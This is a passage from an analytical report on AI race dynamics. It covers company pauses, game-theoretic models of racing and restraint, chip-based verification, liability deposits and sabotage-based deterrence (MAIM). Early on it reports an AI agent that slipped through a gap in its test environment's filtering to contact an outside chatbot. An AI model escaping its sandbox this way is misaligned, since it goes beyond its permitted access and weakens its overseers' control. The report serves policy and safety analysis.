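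The slowdown was also brief. On August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. Astra was public by September 9. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

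### The pause in September

OpenAI soon paused again, this time more broadly. On September 20 an AI agent assigned to look up information found a gap in its test environment's filtering and contacted a public chatbot on the internet. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Although the company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, it stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped using them internally with tools.

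OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. On September 28, it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed on October 1 with new controls that OpenAI later described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its most advanced models during the pause, but ChatGPT and its other public products kept running. Experts who spoke to the Russian outlet BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that the company would give competitors time to catch up, and suspected that publicity was part of the reason for the pause. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause had hurt the company competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before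 labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. OpenAI has not published figures that would show how far the pause set it back against competitors.

No competitor is publicly known to have matched this pause. That is awkward for companies that had just endorsed slowing down, especially Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier. But OpenAI didn't ask anyone to join it, competitors had only six days between the announcement and the restart, and none of them had promised to stop if a single rival did.

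It is harder to tell whether competitors exploited the pause. There is no public evidence that any of them sped up or changed its plans because OpenAI had stopped. But a company already developing AI as fast as it can gains on a paused rival by carrying on, so exploiting a pause may look the same as ignoring it.

### No documented concession

There is no documented evidence that a company or government in any of these cases slowed down, or gave anything up, because a rival looked reckless. There is also no good evidence that any of them was trying to win a concession that way. Showing intent would take something like an internal memo about frightening competitors into a pause, or a public step that made it impossible for a company to stop. The companies have mostly done the opposite, publishing the conditions under which they would slow down and advertising their safety work to employees,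 customers and regulators.

The public record could be incomplete. A company that had frightened a rival into yielding would have no reason to explain how, and a smaller developer that gave up on building the most advanced models would probably blame the cost. Leaders may also say more in private about their willingness to race than they do in essays and policy documents.

People in the industry openly say that careless competitors are a reason to continue. Anthropic used that argument when it withdrew its promise to pause, Marks used it to explain why companies keep building, and American policymakers use it about China. If they mean it, a developer that made itself look more reckless would be more likely to speed up its rivals than to make them yield.

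## Why does shared knowledge of the risk fail to secure restraint?

Many people building AI say openly that it could cause a disaster, but they keep building it. Even if every developer knew the true probability of disaster, some might hide their concern, think the prize worth the risk, or decide that their own restraint would make nobody safer.

### Why a worried developer might hide it

In chicken, a developer that shows it fears disaster also shows that it will probably yield. Suppose A and B both know the true risk and have the payoffs in the original table, but B isn't sure that A believes the evidence. B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a disbeliever who would never stop. A makes a public statement about the risk, B then decides whether to race or pause, and A responds after seeing what B has done. (This example, like the earlier illustrations, comes from no published model.)

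If A is worried about the risk, it will race if B pauses and yield if B races, while a disbeliever will race either way. B therefore gets −1 by pausing, whichever type A is. By racing, B gets 1 if A is worried and −10 if A is a disbeliever. B does better to race if it thinks the chance that A is a disbeliever is below 2/11, or about 18%.

If A always told the truth, B would pause for a disbeliever and race against a worried A, so they would never both race. But a worried A would then get −1 by admitting its fear and 1 by dismissing the danger, so it has a reason to lie. If every worried developer lies, B learns nothing from what A says. B still thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a disbeliever, so it races. A worried A then gains nothing by lying, and when A really is a disbeliever, both race.

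Lying may have a price, for example if leaked documents show what a company really believes. The table shows the equilibrium for different prices.

| Cost of lying to a worried A | Worried developers who dismiss the danger | Chance that B pauses after a dismissal | Chance that both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | Half | 25% | 7.5% |
| 1 | Half | 50% | 5% |
| More than 2 | None | 100% | 0% |

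In the middle two rows, liars do no better than developers who admit their concern, because what they lose by lying cancels what they gain when B pauses. The lies still do harm, since B can't tell when it is facing a real disbeliever.

The public warnings of AI leaders don't fit this argument well, since a leader trying to win at chicken would play the danger down. But leaders speak to employees, customers and governments as well as rivals. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, suggested that companies may support regulation because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety (UChicago Harris, 2026). A company that wants such rules has a reason to talk about the risk.

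### When concern reassures

The incentive reverses in a stag hunt, where a worried A has nothing to gain by hiding its fear. In the earlier example with risks of 20% and 22%, B does better to pause if it thinks A is more than one-third likely to pause. If A's show of concern raises B's estimate from 30% to 40%, B switches from racing to pausing, and A can then pause safely too.

But in a stag hunt, a disbeliever that intends to race also wants B to pause, because it would rather race alone, so it can gain by pretending to be worried. A rival should therefore be slow to trust what developers say in a stag hunt, as it should in chicken, where worried developers have a reason to sound careless. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that once both sides in a stag hunt are sure the other will comply, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, but it is hard for them to become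 sure.

A developer may not know which game its rival thinks they are playing. Admitting fear could then encourage the rival to press on, but hiding it could start a race that neither side wanted.

### Agreeing on the risk but not on the stakes

Two developers can agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to race. In the LessWrong post's model, a developer who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good would race against a paused rival if the risk were below 10%. For a developer who thinks disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If both agree that the risk is 5%, only the first would race.

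Arthur Compton had said that slavery under the Nazis was better than risking the end of mankind, yet he was prepared to go ahead with the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the world was below about three in a million (Polborn 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). The calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. For example, the first hydrogen bomb of its kind exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had misjudged one ingredient.

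Some people would accept a far higher risk than Compton. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

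Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, where patients who refuse the operation will also die, only later. About 170,000 people now die every day. He assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it cured aging, they could live about 1,400 years, the life expectancy at a healthy 20-year-old's death rate. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, it gives people (1 − p) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

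Those limits compare launching now with never launching. If safety research can reduce the risk, waiting is often better. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | All future years count equally | Future years count 3% less for each year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Wait 29 years |
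| 10% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 3.9 years |

When research makes no progress, two people who agree that the risk is 50% can disagree about whether to launch immediately or never, because one of them cares less about the distant future. Attitudes to gambling matter too. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and Bostrom finds that such caution usually makes the best delay somewhat longer.

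He leaves future generations out of the calculation and acknowledges that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. Someone who also cared about future generations would have much more to lose from extinction and less reason to hurry.

Bostrom's argument supports accepting risk but gives little reason to beat a rival. A cure for aging would save people no matter who developed it, so someone persuaded by the argument might gladly yield to a more careful developer. They would be more likely to oppose a long joint pause, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

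A rival can't easily tell whether someone who makes this argument means it. A bluffer can make the same argument, and both bluffers and believers will buy chips and train models. They differ in what they would do if disaster seemed close and the rival still hadn't yielded, but by the time the rival saw that, it might be too late. Earlier behavior offers some clues. A sincere follower of Bostrom would want to wait if research were quickly reducing a high risk, so a developer that refused any delay would either have another motive or think the risk was low.

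Developers can also differ in how much they mind losing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this enmity and study its effect on states that must decide when to deploy a dangerous technology. They think that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might.

In one model of a technology race, a state that is slightly behind is especially dangerous when enmity is high. It is like a runner near the end of a race who may be able to win only by cutting a corner, whereas a runner who is level has a chance of winning honestly and one who is far behind gives up. At lower levels of enmity, the state that is behind waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. Safety research can even increase the total risk, because states may respond by deploying more powerful versions of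 the technology.

### When restraint makes nobody safer

A developer that knows the risk and hates it may still see no point in being careful if its rival is not. In Polborn's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive but more dangerous. The chance of disaster depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, and a disaster harms everyone equally.

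Suppose player B has looser restrictions than player A. A can match B's without adding any risk, and doing so makes A more likely to win. So in any equilibrium where the players don't choose at random, they all have the same restrictions, even if some care much more about safety than others. How loose these restrictions are depends only on the player who most wants to win, because that player has the strongest reason to loosen its own further.

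Polborn gives a formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium. The table applies it to players for whom disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good. If there is no disaster, a player that gives its AI 10% more freedom than its only rival wins 57% of the time in the first column of results and 95% of the time in the second.

| Number of players | Risk of disaster when a small advantage matters little | Risk of disaster when a small advantage usually decides the contest |
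|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

All these players know exactly how the risk depends on their restrictions. A single developer with no rivals would take no risk.

One eager player is enough to endanger the rest. If two players both thought disaster 100 times as bad as winning was good, the risk in the first column would be 0.7%. It would rise to 6.7% if one of them thought disaster only ten times as bad, because the more cautious player would match its rival. A player that pretended to want victory more than it did would therefore make its rival less careful. However, Polborn notes that if more powerful AI also cost more to build, a player with much less interest in winning might hold back.

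Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide limited resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Firms that know the risk can still rationally join an AI race, because a disaster would affect them whether or not they took part. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped create a model of this behavior, told UChicago Harris that "they may as well participate". The same reasoning applies in the "suicide region" of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

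Pressure for speed discourages firms from devoting the computing power and time that safety work requires, which AI researchers call the alignment tax. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number.

The two models differ on whether more competitors increase the danger. Polborn finds that two players are the most dangerous number, as long as nobody values winning more than they fear disaster. With more rivals, a player who loosens restrictions slightly is less likely to win as a result, but would lose just as much in a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms make the race more dangerous, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Which result applies to AI depends partly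 on whether developers can make their systems safer just by restricting them or must spend scarce computing power and staff on safety.

### What rivals know about each other

Knowing a rival's strength, as distinct from knowing the risk, can increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many safety precautions to take. The team with the highest score, capability minus precautions, wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

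The table applies their formulas to two teams that think losing is as bad as disaster. It compares the range of possible capabilities with the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Range of capabilities | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to that advantage | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Twice as large | 0% | 33% | 42% |
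| Four times as large | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, so a risky project wins only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both teams are strong. As capabilities vary more, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance of a close race. But public information can be safer if the teams are less averse to losing and capability matters little.

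The best team always wins in this model, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. If luck matters, a small lead is less valuable, so two states that discover they are close have less reason to cut corners on safety. States that discover they are far apart still compete less. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, except in races where small leads are very likely to decide the winner. In one of the paper's examples, the two are about equally safe when a lead worth a tenth of all safety precautions gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

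Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with a Soviet bluff. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands. The United States instead believed it was behind and built missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to develop the atomic bomb, later said he would have done nothing to support it if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

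Public information can also start a race. Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. It showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they launched their own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model rather than test it, and the cases don't separate the effects of information from those of politics. Khrushchev's boast was about strength rather than recklessness, but it shows how a rival can respond to a threat by speeding up instead of giving up as intended.

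In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. States then become less careful, because each state's precautions slow only itself, while both states share the benefit. If enmity is high (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and nobody knows anyone's capability, each state takes up to 45% fewer precautions when the loser's matter as much as the winner's. A game of chicken over AI requires a second racer to add a lot of danger. That condition gives a frightened developer a reason to yield, but it can also make developers that keep racing less careful.

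### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they know the risks exactly. Their main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

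A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk, so players had no reason to give way to a reckless opponent for their own safety. In this respect the experiment resembles an ordinary race for profit more than a game of chicken.

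| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Share of choices that were Unsafe, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured by which of six gambles they picked, also did not predict whether they chose Safe or Unsafe. People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

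Opponents' behavior seemed to matter more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe than others.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were instead more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

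The rules help explain why a higher maximum risk did so little to discourage people. A player would win a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, which carried only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum was 90%. That player would average about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. But if both players always chose Unsafe, each would average less than 7.

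## What can a cautious actor do against a rival that looks reckless?

Suppose A fears disaster and B looks ready to race whatever A does. If B really will never stop, no offer will change its mind. But B may be bluffing, or racing only because it expects A to give way. A can then try to convince B that A is more likely to race than B thought. It can also try to lower B's critical risk, so that B will pause at a lower estimate of that chance.

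The table applies the critical-risk formula to B, starting from the original payoffs.

| A's response | B's gain from racing if A does not race | B's extra loss from racing if A does | B's critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding or matching | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Offering to pause if B does | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| A penalty of 0.5 for racing | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| A rule that the winner pays the loser 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
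| Sabotage that stops a lone racer half the time | 0.5 | 9 | 5.3% |

### Yielding or matching

Yielding and matching change only B's estimate of whether A will race. If A yields, B knows that A won't race, so B races. Yielding can still be A's best choice if B won't stop and a mutual race would be much more dangerous than a lone one. In the earlier example, where the risk is 5% in a lone race and 30% in a mutual one, A averages −1.45 by yielding and −3 by racing.

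A could do a little better by giving B its safety research. If that cut the risk when B races alone from 5% to 2%, yielding would be worth −1.18 to A. But B would then have more to gain from racing alone, so its critical risk would rise from 22.5% to about 33%, assuming the danger stayed the same when both race and when A races alone.

Matching B works if B is bluffing, because an ordinary B that is sure A will race does best to pause, but it leads to disaster if B will never stop. If B is already racing, A should match it only if A thinks the chance that B will never stop is below about 18%. A also has to convince B that it won't back out, which is hard for a developer known to fear disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma, A should race too, though that won't make B stop.

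### Pausing if the rival pauses

A can instead promise to pause for as long as B does, and to race if B races. B then gets 0 by pausing instead of −1, so it can avoid a disaster without losing the contest. That lowers B's critical risk only slightly, to 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. But B now has to compare that 9% with the chance that A would both notice B racing and race in response. If A has a 50% chance of noticing, B will keep to the pause only if it thinks A is more than 18% likely to respond once it notices.

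A's response is the weak point because once B is racing, A would rather yield than race too, and B knows this. The leader in *Agreements Have a Clock* had the same problem in the first six months of its pause, when everyone knew it would not restart.

Pausing in stages makes the threat to respond to cheating easier to believe. Suppose the developers pause in ten steps, each holding back another tenth of their work at every step, and each takes the next step only after seeing the other take the last one. If the stakes divide evenly, the side that goes first risks 0.1 at a time instead of 1. If B cheats, A can refuse to take the next step, which is a much more believable threat than starting a mutual race. However, both keep racing at reduced speed until the last step. Developers that all wait for proof before moving may also never start, so one of them has to take the first small step on trust.

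### Checking the chips

Any conditional pause depends on what each side can see the other doing. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes how AI chips could provide the evidence. Each chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could confirm facts about the chip's work, such as a model's size or how much computation went into training it. Checking a model's capabilities would be much harder, because the test would have to work even if the developer tried to fool it.

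Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design them together and watch each other's factories. Inspectors could take apart one finished chip in every thousand. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. FlexHEGs might reduce this problem by confirming that a developer had followed a rule without revealing everything else it was doing.

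Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two states would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth W, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. If either state cheats, the other eventually notices and a race begins. Let r be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and c the chance that the state that cheated first wins if it doesn't. The agreement is stable if:

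W × (1 − r) × c < 1

They think it is reasonable to assume that W is at most 1.5 and r is at least 10%. The table shows how the result changes for a state that is keener to win or less worried about catastrophe.

| Value of winning (W) | Perceived risk of catastrophe (r) | A state keeps the agreement if its chance of winning by cheating is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 67% |
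| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 1% | 51% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

A state that cheats and is noticed immediately has about an even chance of winning. Even fairly slow verification can therefore restrain the state in the first row, but the state in the fourth row would cheat for almost any head start.

In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, so a state that discovers cheating has nothing to lose by racing. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. In chicken, that preference makes a player yield. Verification therefore won't stop a state from cheating if it expects its rival to discover the cheating and then yield.

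A stricter kind of agreement avoids this problem by using chips that block forbidden work. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all the major participants, so a state that wanted to leave would first have to manufacture new chips. That would give the others time to react, and A would not have to threaten anything.

But if B found a way around the controls, they would still limit A's chips, and B could gain a large lead. Aarne and Petrie also want the rules to expire regularly so that everyone installs updates. If the states couldn't agree on the next update, all the chips might lock. A state that seemed not to mind this could demand concessions for signing, which would be another game of chicken. One remedy is to let a majority, or even a single state, extend the old rules, although a state could then secretly keep using old rules after agreeing to stricter ones.

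### Making it less profitable to race

Penalties and prize-sharing both reduce what B gains by racing alone. In the original table, a penalty above 1 would remove that gain, and B would pause no matter what it expected A to do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how large such measures would have to be when the harm from a disaster cancels out of a developer's choice. David Tan's first remedy is private liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer deposits money with an independent custodian and loses it if the system is unsafe. Only the developer that deploys can lose its deposit, so this loss does not cancel out.

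In the earlier example, where AGI is 90% likely to be safe and each player loses 50 in a disaster, a developer's expected payoff is 1.7 higher if it deploys than if it is left behind. If it loses its deposit in the 10% of cases where the AGI is unsafe, the deposit has to be more than 17 to deter it. Tan's general rule, which aims to prevent every deployment that would leave the two players worse off in total, requires a much larger deposit. Because a disaster harms both players, the deposit must be twice one player's loss, or 100 here.

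Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he sees the rule as a target for smaller disasters and argues that even a partial deposit would help. Because a payment due after an extinction would be useless, he wants developers to forfeit the money if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His formula doesn't quite match this proposal, since it assumes that developers lose the deposit only when the AGI is unsafe. If a developer were certain to lose its deposit, one-tenth of the amount would be enough to deter it, or 1.7 in the example.

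Tan's second remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share above about 31% makes being left behind better than deploying. His stricter standard requires about 45%. With an equal split, nobody gains by being first. Sharing the prize is the idea behind a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. Tan thinks verification needs such a promise alongside it, because a player that sees its rival about to win may otherwise rush out an unsafe system.

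Tan assumes that a regulator will enforce the deposit. A government could enforce it on domestic companies and bar them from operating until they paid. No authority has that power over the United States and China, so each would have to hand over money or other assets to a custodian that both trusted. A government that expected AGI to bring it total dominance might be willing to lose the deposit.

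Prize-sharing is even harder to enforce between states, because the sharing happens after someone has won. In Tan's model, the winner dominates the loser completely, so nobody could make the winner share. Sharing the technology beforehand would be safer. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block a new model from running until other states had received it, though they think this would be difficult without a trusted intermediary.

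### Commitments made in advance

A cautious developer (A) is easiest for a reckless rival (B) to intimidate if A's leaders can change course under pressure. Laws, treaties and outside auditors can limit that choice, but their effect depends on what they require. If a law makes A pause whatever B does, B knows it can safely race. B has a reason to stop if the law makes A pause only while an independent auditor confirms that B is pausing too. A's leaders can then also answer threats by saying that they have no power to grant B an exception. Such a law only helps if B believes A would resume racing, and it is dangerous if the auditor makes a mistake.

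A law that applies to both developers is better because, as long as the government enforces it, neither can gain by racing. Countries would need a treaty for the same effect.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks a deal will be punished by more than they gained from breaking it. He describes the current race as a game of chicken and suggests that a future superintelligence would also learn from the agreement how to remedy the cheating that created it. A penalty larger than the gain would reduce B's critical risk to zero if B expected the penalty to be imposed. But a developer that cheated to build a superintelligence would probably try to prevent the system from punishing it.

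Advance instructions can also limit the damage if neither side yields. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer considered players who let delegates, such as AI systems, act for them. A safe Pareto improvement changes the delegates' instructions so that no player ends up worse off, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method in which delegates heading for a bad outcome switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

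Suppose A's and B's delegates would each race 10% of the time, so both race 1% of the time. A and B tell their delegates to choose exactly as before, but to carry out a joint shutdown whenever both would have raced. The shutdown is worth −2 to each side, compared with −10 if both race, so each side's average payoff rises from −0.1 to −0.02. A and B don't have to agree on who would have won, and the title of *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) refers to this advantage.

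The delegates must keep acting as though they would lose 10 in a clash. If they acted on the real loss of 2, their critical risk would be 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. In the mixed equilibrium, each would race half the time and average −0.5, which is worse than no agreement.

A reckless B has little reason to refuse this arrangement, because its delegate would win just as often as before. For the same reason, the arrangement doesn't stop B from forcing A to back down. Each side would also need to check the other's instructions, since a developer that knew a clash would no longer be fatal might secretly tell its delegate to be more aggressive.

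### Threatening the rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states won't wait passively while a rival builds a superintelligence that could dominate them. They expect states to threaten to sabotage the project, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and, if those fail, through physical attacks on data centers. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Nuclear powers deter each other by being able to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks before its rival can finish the project.

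Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this kind of deterrence a promising alternative to racing because it slows both sides down. Critics at RAND object that a racer has little to lose, because if sabotage only stops its project, it ends up roughly where pausing would have left it. The critical-risk formula supports their objection. Sabotage that works half the time lowers B's critical risk to about 5%, but B still prefers to race if A doesn't.

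To deter B completely, A has to threaten something worse, such as a risk of war. Suppose sabotage has a 10% chance of starting a war worth −10 to each side, and otherwise stops B half the time. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55 to B, so B should pause.

But A faces the same risk. If it attacks, its average payoff is −1.45, compared with −1 if it lets B win. B can work this out and ignore the threat. The threat is believable if A fears being dominated much more than this. If A's payoff from B's victory were −8, attacking would be better for A, with an average payoff of −4.6.

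### A second game of chicken

Suppose A has begun limited attacks and B is still racing. Each can now back down or escalate, and if both escalate, the crash is a nuclear war. With the payoffs in the original table, A will escalate only if it thinks B is less than 10% likely to do the same. If A's payoff from losing to B were −8, this threshold, A's critical risk, would rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third, and A would be harder to frighten into backing down.

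Appearing reckless about war therefore matters too. A government that wants to prevent an AI disaster has to seem willing to risk nuclear war, and the rival racing to build AI can try to seem even more willing.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney examines this contest with the United States as the racer and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole sequence. These are his personal judgments, but they show that MAIM could fail even if both countries understood the danger.

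Delaney also describes how each side could try to win. Americans might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. China could respond by starting with cyberattacks and gradually escalating to more serious attacks. The United States could promise severe retaliation in advance, which Delaney lists as an option for people who would rather see America race than give in. If both countries followed this advice, each would be committing itself to stand firm.

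The two could also settle. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack American data centers, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. The United States would then lose much less by backing down, because it would not be giving China the lead.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

A saboteur has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a country could see a rival buying chips for ordinary cloud computing, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. It could also miss a real breakthrough, because chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but progress also depends on better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model. A country that fears its rival will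 attack by mistake may also decide to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They want states to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They write that in most forecasts the step from there to superintelligence takes months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections.

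The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this last argument circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it would have to make the threat first to get the inspections.

Critics also doubt that MAIM has a clear red line, meaning an act that everyone knows will bring a response. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a racer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, like the child in Schelling's example who dangles his feet in the water.

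Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. States could also clarify their limits by talking, or by starting with mild sabotage. But an imprecise threshold leaves room for error in a game of chicken, because a player who doesn't know where the danger begins can't tell when to back down.

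Sabotage may not be effective enough, either. MIRI points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, the saboteur has to threaten wider attacks. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He fears that MAIM would leave each side watching for a reason to start a war, and would encourage a racer to finish before anyone could stop it.

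Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would help even against a rival determined to race at all costs. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. But protecting data centers also removes the saboteur's milder options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if only missiles could stop the project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security has to be good enough to keep AI models away from criminals and terrorists, but poor enough for rival states to see inside projects and disrupt them.

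Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up in AI and protects itself against attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans could make war less likely, but they give a cautious country no way to stop a rival that might lose control of its AI. Mazarr worries less about that gap than Hendrycks and Khoja do, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly.

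Aarne and Petrie suggest a gentler form of MAIM. AI chips could require regular licenses from other countries, so that each bloc could shut down much of the other's AI computing without firing a missile. A country that was behind could use this power to negotiate a slowdown. The licenses would make a clash less damaging, but either side could still threaten a shutdown to get its way.

### What players did when they fell behind

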